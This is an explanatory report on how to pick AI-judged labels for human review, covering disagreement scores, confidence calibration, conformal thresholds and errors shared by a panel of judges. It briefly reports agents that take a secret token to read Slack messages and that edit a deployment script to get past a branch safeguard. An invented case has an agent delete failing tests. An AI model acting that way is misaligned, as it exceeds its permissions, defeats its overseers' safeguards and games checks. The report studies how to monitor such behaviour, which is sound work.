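# Choosing which AI-labelled cases humans should check: disagreement, low confidence, random audits and stratification

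## AI feedback and the limited supply of human review

AI feedback means labels, scores or preferences that a language model produces and developers use to train or evaluate a model. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training moves the model towards the kind they preferred. Human comparisons take time and money, so developers began using language models to make them instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two ways to use AI feedback in training. Developers either fit a reward model (a second model that predicts which answer the AI would prefer) to the AI's labels, or take a reward from the AI directly. Language models also grade other models before and after release.

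Machine judgement is now very cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave three low-priced language models 5,003 judgements to make, each about one piece of work and one criterion, at a cost of 2 to 20 dollars per model. An hour of one expert's time can cost more than that. Privacy also limits the supply of reviewers, since *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a company has a model customised on its private data, often only its own specialists may see all of it. As a result, models do most of the labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs. Human annotators took part in the stage that produced about one million of them, and models alone handled the rest.

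Someone therefore has to choose which cases people check. They can review cases where several AI judges disagree, cases where the judges are unsure, a random sample, or a set number from each type of scenario. These methods differ most in how well they catch mistakes that all the judges make. When three models give the same wrong label, nothing in the labels reveals the error.

### How a judge produces a label

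A judge is a model that labels or scores a case. The case may be a single answer, a pair of answers, or the transcript of an agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor). The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the case and instructions. Xu and colleagues, for instance, include a description of the task, the end user's principles for choosing between answers, and a few worked examples.

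*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a method from the AI company Anthropic, shows the whole path from case to training. The model in training writes two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model then reads the conversation, the two responses as options A and B, and one written principle drawn at random from a list of 16, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and to "B" as its answer and rescale them to sum to one:

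p(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Anthropic's researchers kept the fraction as the label, so that it recorded how strong each preference was. They trained a preference model on these labels and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The training data combined 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent and no longer matched how often it was right. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

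A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. In one version of the method the judge marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An essential criterion has weight 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer meets all but the important one, the reward is 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. If the judge wrongly marks the important criterion as met, the reward is 1.0, and the training procedure cannot detect the error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that gives undesirable properties negative weights and credits a response for avoiding them.

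When developers evaluate a model, they count the AI's labels. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model graded what each did on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The new model received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, and the old one received 73. Counts this small depend heavily on the monitor's accuracy. If it had missed 20 such cases for the new model alone, the true gap would be 19 cases instead of 39.

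Laboratories check their AI judges against people. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges at OpenAI that read ChatGPT conversations and score any misbehaviour by the assistant from 0 (none) to 7. OpenAI compared these scores with human experts' labels on a test set drawn from real traffic and from conversations in which human testers tried to provoke failures. GPT-5 matched the experts more closely than the older o3, which matched them more closely than o1. OpenAI deliberately included more bad behaviour in the test set than ordinary traffic contains. This is a sensible use of scarce experts when bad cases are rare, but a judge's error rate on such a set can't be taken as its error rate on ordinary traffic.

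### Why labels about intent are hard to verify

Software can check some labels by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running a program's tests. Gunjal and colleagues treat such checks as the special case of their formula with a single criterion, whether the output matches the correct answer. Liu and colleagues note that complex human preferences often do not reduce to rules of that sort. Rubrics do not remove this difficulty; *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

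A label such as "did what the user wanted" depends on the user's intent, which may not appear in the transcript. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. The assistant chose rows and offered no backup, and the user ran the code and lost the data. Only the user's annoyed reply made the mistake clear, so a reviewer who had read just the request and the code could easily have approved the response.

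Agents raise the same problem with higher stakes, because much of what they do is neither requested nor forbidden. In the Astra replay, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. No one had given it permission to extract the token. In another case, the user wanted emergency changes deployed straight from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard blocked deployment from anywhere but the main branch, so the model edited the deployment script to allow an exception. One reader will say the user asked for exactly this, and another will say no user expects the model to rewrite a safeguard without telling them. OpenAI defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, so the judge has to predict how a hypothetical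 user would react.

The designer's intentions are also hard to pin down. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI acknowledges that people can interpret such a sentence in many ways and so rank the same answers differently. When it compared an AI ranker that applied the Spec with the views of members of the public, the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements include both the ranker's mistakes and differences of opinion, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many there are of each.

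People also often disagree with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch took six collections of essays, dialogues and answers that several people had graded on ordered scales, and compared each rater's grade with the rounded average of the others. The rate of exact matches ranged from 51% to 73%. The human label in these collections is also a rounded average, and for the learners' essays almost half the averages fell exactly midway between two grades, so the rounding rule decided the label. A reference label, meaning a human reviewer's label that others treat as the standard, can therefore be wrong or close to arbitrary. Careful procedure helps. Liu and colleagues required their annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to check code by having it executed. The annotators remained responsible for the final judgement even when a language model assisted them.

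An AI judge may be uncertain about a case because it lacks knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, or because people disagree about the case, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but only measure aleatoric uncertainty more exactly. The judge can be equally uncertain for either reason, but a human check settles only the epistemic kind.

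### What a review is for

Which cases people should check depends on the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to correct labels, reviewers should check the ones that are probably wrong, because confirming a correct label changes nothing. Xu and colleagues direct people to the pairs that the language model has probably mislabelled, and report label quality comparable to full human annotation with 6 to 7 percent of the human labels it would require.

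Estimating the judge's error rate requires a different way of choosing cases. The checked cases must represent all the cases, or reviewers must know how likely each one was to be chosen and correct for it. Checking only suspicious cases will make the judge look far worse than it is. OpenAI's measurements show how hard cases can mislead, although they tracked a model's misbehaviour and used labels from AI graders. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. One used prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them, and the other replayed a uniform sample of real conversations. For content that assists violent wrongdoing, the rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in actual use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000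 turns. The forecast from the uniform sample was also a fall. Over the 13 comparisons in which the real rate changed by at least half, the hard prompts gave the right direction 7 times and the uniform sample 12 times.

Discovery is the search for kinds of error that nobody has listed yet. The first example of a new failure is far more useful here than the fiftieth example of a known one, so reviewers want varied and unusual cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Information other than the labels can also help reviewers find failures. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

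Rarity limits discovery more than anything else. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of a million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about one in ten, and reviewers may not recognise it from one appearance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With roughly 700,000 conversations, a thousand times more than human reviewers work with, they could draw conclusions about types that occurred more often than about once in 35,000.

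### The vocabulary, with an invented example

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 transcripts of an agent at work. Each member of a panel of three judges reads every transcript and labels it "did what the user wanted" or "did not", and the company keeps the majority label. (Panels can also be used in training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that uses the scores of several judges, and the spread between them, as the reward.) Human reviewers can check 500 transcripts, so the review budget is n = 500 out of N = 10,000. The example assumes that the reviewers' reference labels are always right.

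| Group of transcripts | Cases | Majority label wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges split | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |
| Judges agree with high confidence; literal instruction and evident purpose diverge | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Judges agree with low confidence | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Judges agree, all other cases | 6,900 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 620 | 6.2% |

All the judges on the panel give the same label in 8,500 cases, called agreed cases. In 170 of these, or 2%, the label is wrong. These shared errors make up more than a quarter of all the wrong labels.

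The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of cases on which every judge is wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. With only two labels, judges who are all wrong must agree, so β is 170 out of 10,000, or 1.7%. With more labels, judges can all be wrong without agreeing. If the correct severity is 4 and the judges answer 1, 2 and 3, the case looks like an ordinary disagreement.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much two judges' mistakes fall on the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, both will be wrong on about 1% of cases when their mistakes are unrelated, and on 10% when their mistakes are identical. Real judges fall somewhere in between, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that they were wrong on the same cases far more often than expected by chance.

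Confidence is a number meant to express how likely a judge's label is to be right, such as the probability that Anthropic's feedback model assigned to option A. A random audit is human review of cases chosen at random, regardless of the judges' labels or confidence. A stratum is a group of cases, such as one scenario type, from which reviewers draw a set number. The review probability, π, is the known chance that a given case goes to a human. If a fair coin toss decides whether a case is reviewed, π = 0.5.

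The 600 agreed cases in the second row of the table all belong to one scenario type. In a typical case, a user might tell the agent to get rid of the test failures before the evening's release, and the agent deletes the failing tests. The failures are gone but the fault in the program is still there, and all three judges label the transcript "did what the user wanted" with high confidence.

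## Reviewing the cases on which judges disagree

If a case has one right label and two judges label it differently, at least one judge is wrong. Checking the cases on which judges disagree therefore seems a natural use of a small review budget, and researchers were choosing cases this way long before language models existed.

### From committees of students to panels of judges

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the method in *Query by Committee* (1992). They wanted a program to learn a rule from as few labelled examples as possible. Their procedure trains a committee of "students" on the same examples, then looks for a new input that half of them label positive and half negative. A "teacher" who knows the rule supplies the correct label, the students retrain with that example added, and the search begins again.

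They illustrated this with a guessing game. The teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner names a number, and the teacher replies "higher" or "lower". The replies narrow the interval in which the secret can lie. If the learner names numbers at random, most of its questions soon become useless. Once the interval is 0.01 wide, 99 questions in 100 fall outside it, and the learner already knows their answers. A large committee of students, each with a guess from somewhere in the interval, splits evenly near the middle. Asking there halves the interval and yields one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. Ten such questions shrink the interval about a thousandfold. In the two simple models that Seung and colleagues studied, error fell exponentially with the number of questions when a committee chose them, and much more slowly when they were chosen at random.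 Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, showed that two students are enough for the exponential fall if the average information from a question never drops below some positive minimum.

These results assume that the students can represent the true rule exactly and that the teacher never errs. Under these assumptions, the true rule is always among the rules that fit the examples. If all of those rules give the same answer for a new input, that answer must be right, and there is no need to ask the teacher. A panel of language models can agree and still be wrong, because the correct reading of a transcript may be one that no judge on the panel would give.

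The committee also learns from each answer, but a panel usually stays fixed while people review its labels, so overturning one label corrects that case and leaves the other 9,999 unchanged.

### Scoring disagreement

When there are more disputed cases than reviewers can check, a developer needs a score to rank them. Vote entropy follows directly from query by committee. If vₖ of the J judges choose label k, then

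H = −Σ (vₖ/J) log₂(vₖ/J)

When three judges split two to one, the entropy of their votes is (2/3 × 0.585) + (1/3 × 1.585), or 0.92 bits. The entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 bit when they split evenly between two labels.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of judges who give different labels. When three judges split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the score is 0.67.

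Where judges give numbers, the developer can use the variance of the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, define it for scores r₁ to r_J with mean r̄ as

D = (1/J) Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

The choice of score can reverse the order of review. Suppose that three judges rate an agent's behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4:

| Severity scores | Vote entropy (bits) | Pairwise disagreement | Variance |
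|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 3.56 |

Entropy and pairwise disagreement rank a case scored 1, 2, 3 above one scored 0, 0, 4, because they treat any two different labels as equally far apart. Variance ranks the 0, 0, 4 case higher, which is probably better for severity scores, since one judge saw a grave problem where the other two saw none. Variance has no meaning for labels with no natural order, such as types of error.

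Variance also identifies disputed cases reliably only if the judges use the scale in the same way. If one judge always scores a point higher than the others, every case looks disputed. Afrin and Shihab rescale each judge's scores using a separate set of calibration cases, but they note that a judge may still be unusually harsh or lenient on a particular prompt.

None of the three scores detects an error that all the judges share. If the correct severity in the first row of the table is 4, every judge is wrong by 3 points and every score is still zero. Adding the same amount to each judge's rating does not change the variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the ratings alone can recover such an error.

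### What a second judge exposes

How much disagreement reveals depends on how often two judges are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for cases that share the same true label. Take the transcripts in which the agent did not do what the user wanted, and suppose that one judge wrongly approves a share p₁ of them and another a share p₂. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first judge is wrong and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of each is √(p(1−p)). Error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

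joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap that comes from judges finding the same cases hard. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two judges can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage, C, as the share of the better judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

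C = 1 − joint error rate / min(p₁, p₂)

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent, and C is 0.9. The joint rate can rise as far as 5%, where C is zero. For 1,000 transcripts that both judges should have rejected, the formulas give:

| Error correlation ρ | Both judges wrong | Disagreements to review | Better judge's 50 errors exposed | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
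| 0 | 5 | 140 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 114 | 32 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 88 | 19 | 0.38 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Because the two error rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1 here, and coverage has already fallen to zero at 0.69. In the last row, reviewers would still receive 50 disagreements and would find the better judge right in all 50. Someone who looked only at those reviews would conclude that the better judge makes no mistakes, although it has wrongly approved 50 transcripts.

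When the judges' errors are independent, C is one minus the worse judge's error rate, so even a poor second judge can be useful. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time would still expose 70% of the better judge's errors, but reviewers would have to check 320 disagreements instead of 140.

Gorbett and colleagues measured coverage for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, on five collections of true and false claims. They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The first used a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the model's internal activity. Coverage averaged 0.39 with one kind of probe and 0.43 with another, so disagreement missed most of the better model's errors. The second used the model's immediate answer to whether the claim was true. Median coverage was then only 0.03 for a set of simple factual statements, 0.16 for a test of whether one sentence follows from another,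 and 0.01 for film reviews, partly because the models said yes too readily and so accepted the same false claims. Judges that reason before they answer, or that work from a detailed rubric, might do better, but the experiment did not include them.

Adding a third judge reduces the number of errors that all the judges share only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different cases from the other two. Judges whose errors are correlated provide fewer independent votes than there are judges.

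### Experiments in choosing comparisons by disagreement

Most experiments on this rule test whether a model learns faster from labels chosen by disagreement than from those chosen at random. In an early test in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games, which improved efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks.

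Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the same approach with language and found no gain. They used a large collection of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, their method drew 16 comparisons at random and asked for the human verdict on the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096. They tried three ways of choosing:

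- the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, measured by variance
- the comparison about which the model was least confident
- the comparison to which one randomly picked member gave the highest predicted reward

Over five training runs, none of these did significantly better than random choice.

To find out why, they built an artificial labeller whose probabilities they knew exactly, so they could compare the ensemble's disagreement on each case with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. (A value of 1 would mean that more disagreement always meant more error, and 0 would mean no relation.) Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike. All began as copies of one pre-trained language model and differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and in which half of the data they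 were trained on. Fine-tuning works well because a model stays close to what it has already learned, which also keeps the copies close to one another.

They offer a separate explanation for why selecting cases by low confidence failed. The model was often unsure because people's preferences between the two summaries varied, and a single human verdict on such a pair carries little information. The study covers only one task, and they suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might do better.

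Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The clearest success is in mathematics. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. The model had many separate output layers, and a label was requested only where their outputs disagreed or their average prediction was uncertain. This matched the results of training on all 100,000 solutions with half the labels, and beat random selection by 3.3% at the same labelling budget. Using both signals worked better than using either alone. The outputs shared almost everything, as Gleave and Irving's ensemble members did, so the method can work despite a common origin. It may have worked better here than for Gleave and Irving because the labels came from another language model and a mathematical step is usually either right or wrong. *Reviving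 The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also reports gains over other selection methods for reward models, using a statistical measure of how informative a comparison would be for training the model's final layer. This rule favours varied pairs with moderate differences in reward, so its success is not direct evidence that selecting cases by disagreement works.

For preference data, choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone has often worked no better than choosing at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each prompt and used an ensemble to decide which two answers an AI judge should compare. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome raised the trained model's average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for a random pair. The two rules were about equally good for training a reward model. Two methods that selected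 pairs with a large predicted difference in quality raised the average by 0.120 and 0.127. Comparisons between similarly good answers are hard to judge, and the model apparently also learns little from them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule that selects the prompts on which the model's own answers are most uncertain. The rule gave no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. It protected one small model from occasional collapses in general ability, but all the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a disagreement-based method on 12 simulated control tasks. With computer-generated preferences, the method equalled or beat other algorithms on most tasks but failed badly on two. With preferences from many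 human annotators, no method did better when it chose its comparisons than when it drew them at random.

Developers can still use disagreement to correct labels despite these experiments, because a disputed case can be a poor training example and still be much more likely than average to have a wrong label. Gleave and Irving's correlations are more directly relevant to correcting labels, and suggest that disagreement among near-copies of a model weakly predicts error. Judges from different developers should differ more than copies of one model, but how much more has to be measured.

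### The rule applied to the 10,000 transcripts

In the invented example, the three judges split on 1,500 transcripts, and the majority label is wrong in 450 of them. With three judges and two labels, every split is two against one, so all 1,500 transcripts have the same disagreement score and the company has to choose 500 of them at random to review. It can expect to find about 150 wrong labels. A random 500 from the whole set would contain about 31, so reviewing the splits finds nearly five times as many wrong labels to correct.

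Reviewing only split cases misses all 170 shared errors, whatever the budget. If the company reviewed all 1,500 split cases, it would correct 450 labels and leave 170 wrong, including the 120 from the scenario in which instruction and purpose diverge. If it then assumed the agreed labels were correct, it would estimate the panel's original error rate at 4.5% (450 in 10,000), when the true rate is 6.2%. Reviewing only 500 split cases and scaling up would give the same estimate, because a 30% error rate across 1,500 cases also means 450 errors.

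The assumption that reviewers are always right also flatters the rule, because real judges often split on the cases that divide people too.

### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical researchers made the same mistake when they evaluated new diagnostic tests. The best available method of diagnosis can be slow or expensive, so they often compared a new test with an existing one that was sometimes wrong. Some researchers then used a better method to settle the cases where the two tests disagreed, assumed that both were right where they agreed, and calculated the new test's accuracy from the revised results. This practice is called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

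The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advises against revising results by rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Rechecking the nine conflicts with a more accurate method resolves eight in favour of the new test and one in favour of the existing test. After these revisions, the new test appears to agree with the "truth" in 219 of 220 cases, or 99.5%.

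Both tests are wrong for 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree. Six of the seven have the disease but tested negative on both. The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The revised table would put sensitivity at 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. The new test misses seven patients with the disease, and the old test is positive for one of them, so coverage is only 0.14.

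The revision can raise the new test's apparent agreement but never lower it, because only the conflicting cases are retested. The FDA points out that settling the conflicts by tossing a coin would also raise the apparent agreement. It says investigators must apply the reference method to at least some of the patients on whom the tests agree to estimate accuracy without bias.

Laboratory scientists treat this as verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences whether anyone checks it. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence in laboratory medicine, gives discrepant testing as an example. Investigators can still examine conflicting results to learn what went wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which assessed a test for infected joints, reports the results of retesting conflicting samples where enough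 material remained, but leaves the performance figures unrevised.

Reviewing disagreements can also show which of two tests is better, because errors that both tests make don't affect the difference between their totals. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the old test in one, so the new test made seven fewer errors on these patients. The full data confirm this, with 8 errors for the new test and 15 for the old, but the disagreements alone could not have shown either total.

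*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* uses the same principle to compare an updated model with its predecessor. Reviewers judged 307 of 4,302 cases, and the method combined their verdicts with information from other sources. It estimated that the new model correctly cleared 87.5% of negative cases, close to the 88.9% found in a separate validation. The old model correctly cleared 72.7%.

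A company replacing one AI judge with another could do the same. Suppose an earlier random audit put the old judge's error rate at 8%. The company runs both judges on 10,000 transcripts with two possible labels, and reviewers check the 400 on which they differ. If the new judge is right in 300 and the old one in 100, the new judge made 200 fewer errors, so its error rate is about 6%. The calculation works only because the earlier audit included cases that nobody had disputed.

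## Reviewing the cases on which judges report low confidence

Every agreed case has a disagreement score of zero, so a panel's votes can't rank the agreed cases. In the invented example, that leaves 8,500 of the 10,000 transcripts unranked. Reported confidence can rank them, because judges may report high confidence in one unanimous label and low confidence in another. Reviewers who follow this rule start with the least confident labels and work upwards until the budget runs out.

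### Where a confidence comes from

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the probability that a model assigns to its own label, as with Anthropic's feedback model. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. With those models, a developer can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number beside its verdict, or run the same prompt several times and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict. If eight out of ten runs agree, the confidence is 0.8.

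Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, vary the prompt instead, to imitate a group of people. Their method, Simulated Annotators, puts a few of one person's past preferences into the prompt as worked examples and reads off the judge's probabilities for the new case. It repeats this with examples from other people, usually five in all, and averages the results. For N simulated annotators, the confidence is

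c(x) = max over labels y of (1/N) Σⱼ P(y | x, examples from annotator j)

If the five prompts put 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 on answer A, the label is A with a confidence of 0.66, the average of the five. Imitating real people may matter less than varying the prompts. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo kept most of the improvement on one of their two datasets.

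Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, averages the two probabilities it gives to the same answer, and uses the entropy of that average as the uncertainty score. If the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 in both positions, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the answer moves to second place, the average is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

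A panel's vote margin can serve as a measure of confidence, so reviewing cases where judges disagree is a special case of reviewing those with low confidence. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used the margin to predict the winners of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the real results was 0.14 over all cases, 0.29 where the margin was at least 0.6, and 0.27 where the vote was unanimous. The intervals around these figures are wide, but requiring unanimity instead of a 0.6 margin halved the number of usable predictions with no visible gain in accuracy.

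### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. Of all the labels with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort cases into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

This is the expected calibration error, and 0 is perfect.

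Choosing cases for review by confidence works only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it is useless for finding errors.

A judge can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every case, its calibration is perfect, but reviewers have no idea where to start. If it reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, it is badly overconfident, and reviewers could still find every error by starting at the bottom of the list. Badshah and colleagues found a real example when Llama-3.1-70B judged pairs of chatbot answers:

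| Source of confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Number written by the judge | 0.073 | 0.472 |
| Label probability | 0.138 | 0.735 |
| Agreement of verdicts across both orders | 0.129 | 0.720 |
| Probability averaged across both orders | 0.112 | 0.736 |

The written number had the best calibration of the four, but reviewers who followed it would have done slightly worse than by picking cases at random. The written numbers from the other three judges in the study were also no more than marginally better than chance at ranking errors.

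### A threshold with a guarantee

Ranking cases doesn't tell a developer where to stop reviewing. Jung and colleagues set the stopping point with a statistical test, so that the labels nobody reviews will agree with people at a chosen rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of cases that the judge will face. The main experiments used 500.
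2. The judge labels the same cases and gives a confidence for each.
3. The developer chooses α, the largest acceptable share of disagreements with people among the labels that the system keeps, and δ, the acceptable risk of missing that target.
4. For a threshold λ, the developer counts the n calibration cases with confidence of at least λ and the k disagreements among them. The upper bound on the true disagreement rate is R⁺(λ), the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.
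5. The developer starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. The final threshold is the last one before R⁺ rises above α.

Suppose that α and δ are both 10% and that 200 calibration cases clear a threshold. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, there would be 14 or fewer disagreements only about 9% of the time. The threshold therefore passes with 14 disagreements and fails with 15, so the observed rate has to be 7% or lower. Small samples need a lower observed rate, and a threshold with fewer than 22 cases above it cannot pass even if the judge agrees with people on all of them.

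With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the final threshold λ* satisfies

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ*) ≥ 1 − α

The full system starts with a cheap judge and passes the cases it is unsure about to stronger ones, each with its own confidence threshold. It leaves a case unlabelled if no judge is confident enough. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, three judges together labelled 56% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The test makes this reliable. When the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo alone, without the test, and took the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement was under 10%, it labelled 58% of the cases but met the target in fewer than half of the splits.

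The guarantee covers only future cases that resemble the calibration set, although it still held under one realistic change, when the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots. The search also assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, whether confidence was measured by label probabilities or Simulated Annotators. They instead trained a small network to rank cases by likely agreement, and the resulting thresholds met their targets more often.

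### Versions from 2026

*SCOPE* uses a less demanding test. For the calibration labels that a threshold would keep, let E be 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The threshold is acceptable if

Σ (E − α) ≤ −1

Each correct label adds to a safety margin and each wrong one reduces it. With 200 labels and α at 10%, this method allows 19 errors, compared with 14 under the binomial test, so the system can keep more labels. But it only guarantees that the error rate meets the target on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, not for the one actually drawn. At a 10% target, the average error rates in Badshah and colleagues' main experiments were between 9.7% and 9.9%, which suggests that many individual splits exceeded the target. The share of cases that the judge kept ranged from 25% for a small model on a difficult benchmark to 98% for a larger one on an easier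 benchmark.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), looks for ways to settle unsure cases without a person. When the judge is unsure whether a factual answer is correct, it searches the web and judges again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. On a set of search-engine questions, with a 20% error target, this raised the share of cases that one small judge could settle from 7% to 82%. Searching helps when the judge lacks a fact, but it can't find what a particular user wanted from an agent. Even for factual questions, the extra evidence left the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

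Two other papers extend the method to new settings. Confidence becomes a poor guide when a judge picks the best of many answers, because the probability spreads across all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that with 20 candidates, confidence was almost unrelated to agreement for the weakest judge they tested. They restored the relation by having the judge shortlist candidates first. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies the guarantee to a panel of judges, which can pass a pair to human reviewers when it is unsure.

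### What an average guarantee can hide

All these guarantees describe an average over the labels that the system keeps. In the invented example, the panel's label is right in 98% of the 8,500 agreed cases, but in only 80% of the 600 cases in the scenario type where the literal instruction and the evident purpose diverge.

Suppose the company keeps only the 7,500 agreed cases with high confidence. These include all 600 cases from the difficult scenario, and 120 of the 7,500 labels are wrong. A calibration set of 500 such cases would contain about 40 from that scenario and eight errors. With δ at 10%, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.6%, so the panel would pass even if the company demanded 97% agreement. The guarantee would be correct even though one in five of the labels in that scenario would be wrong.

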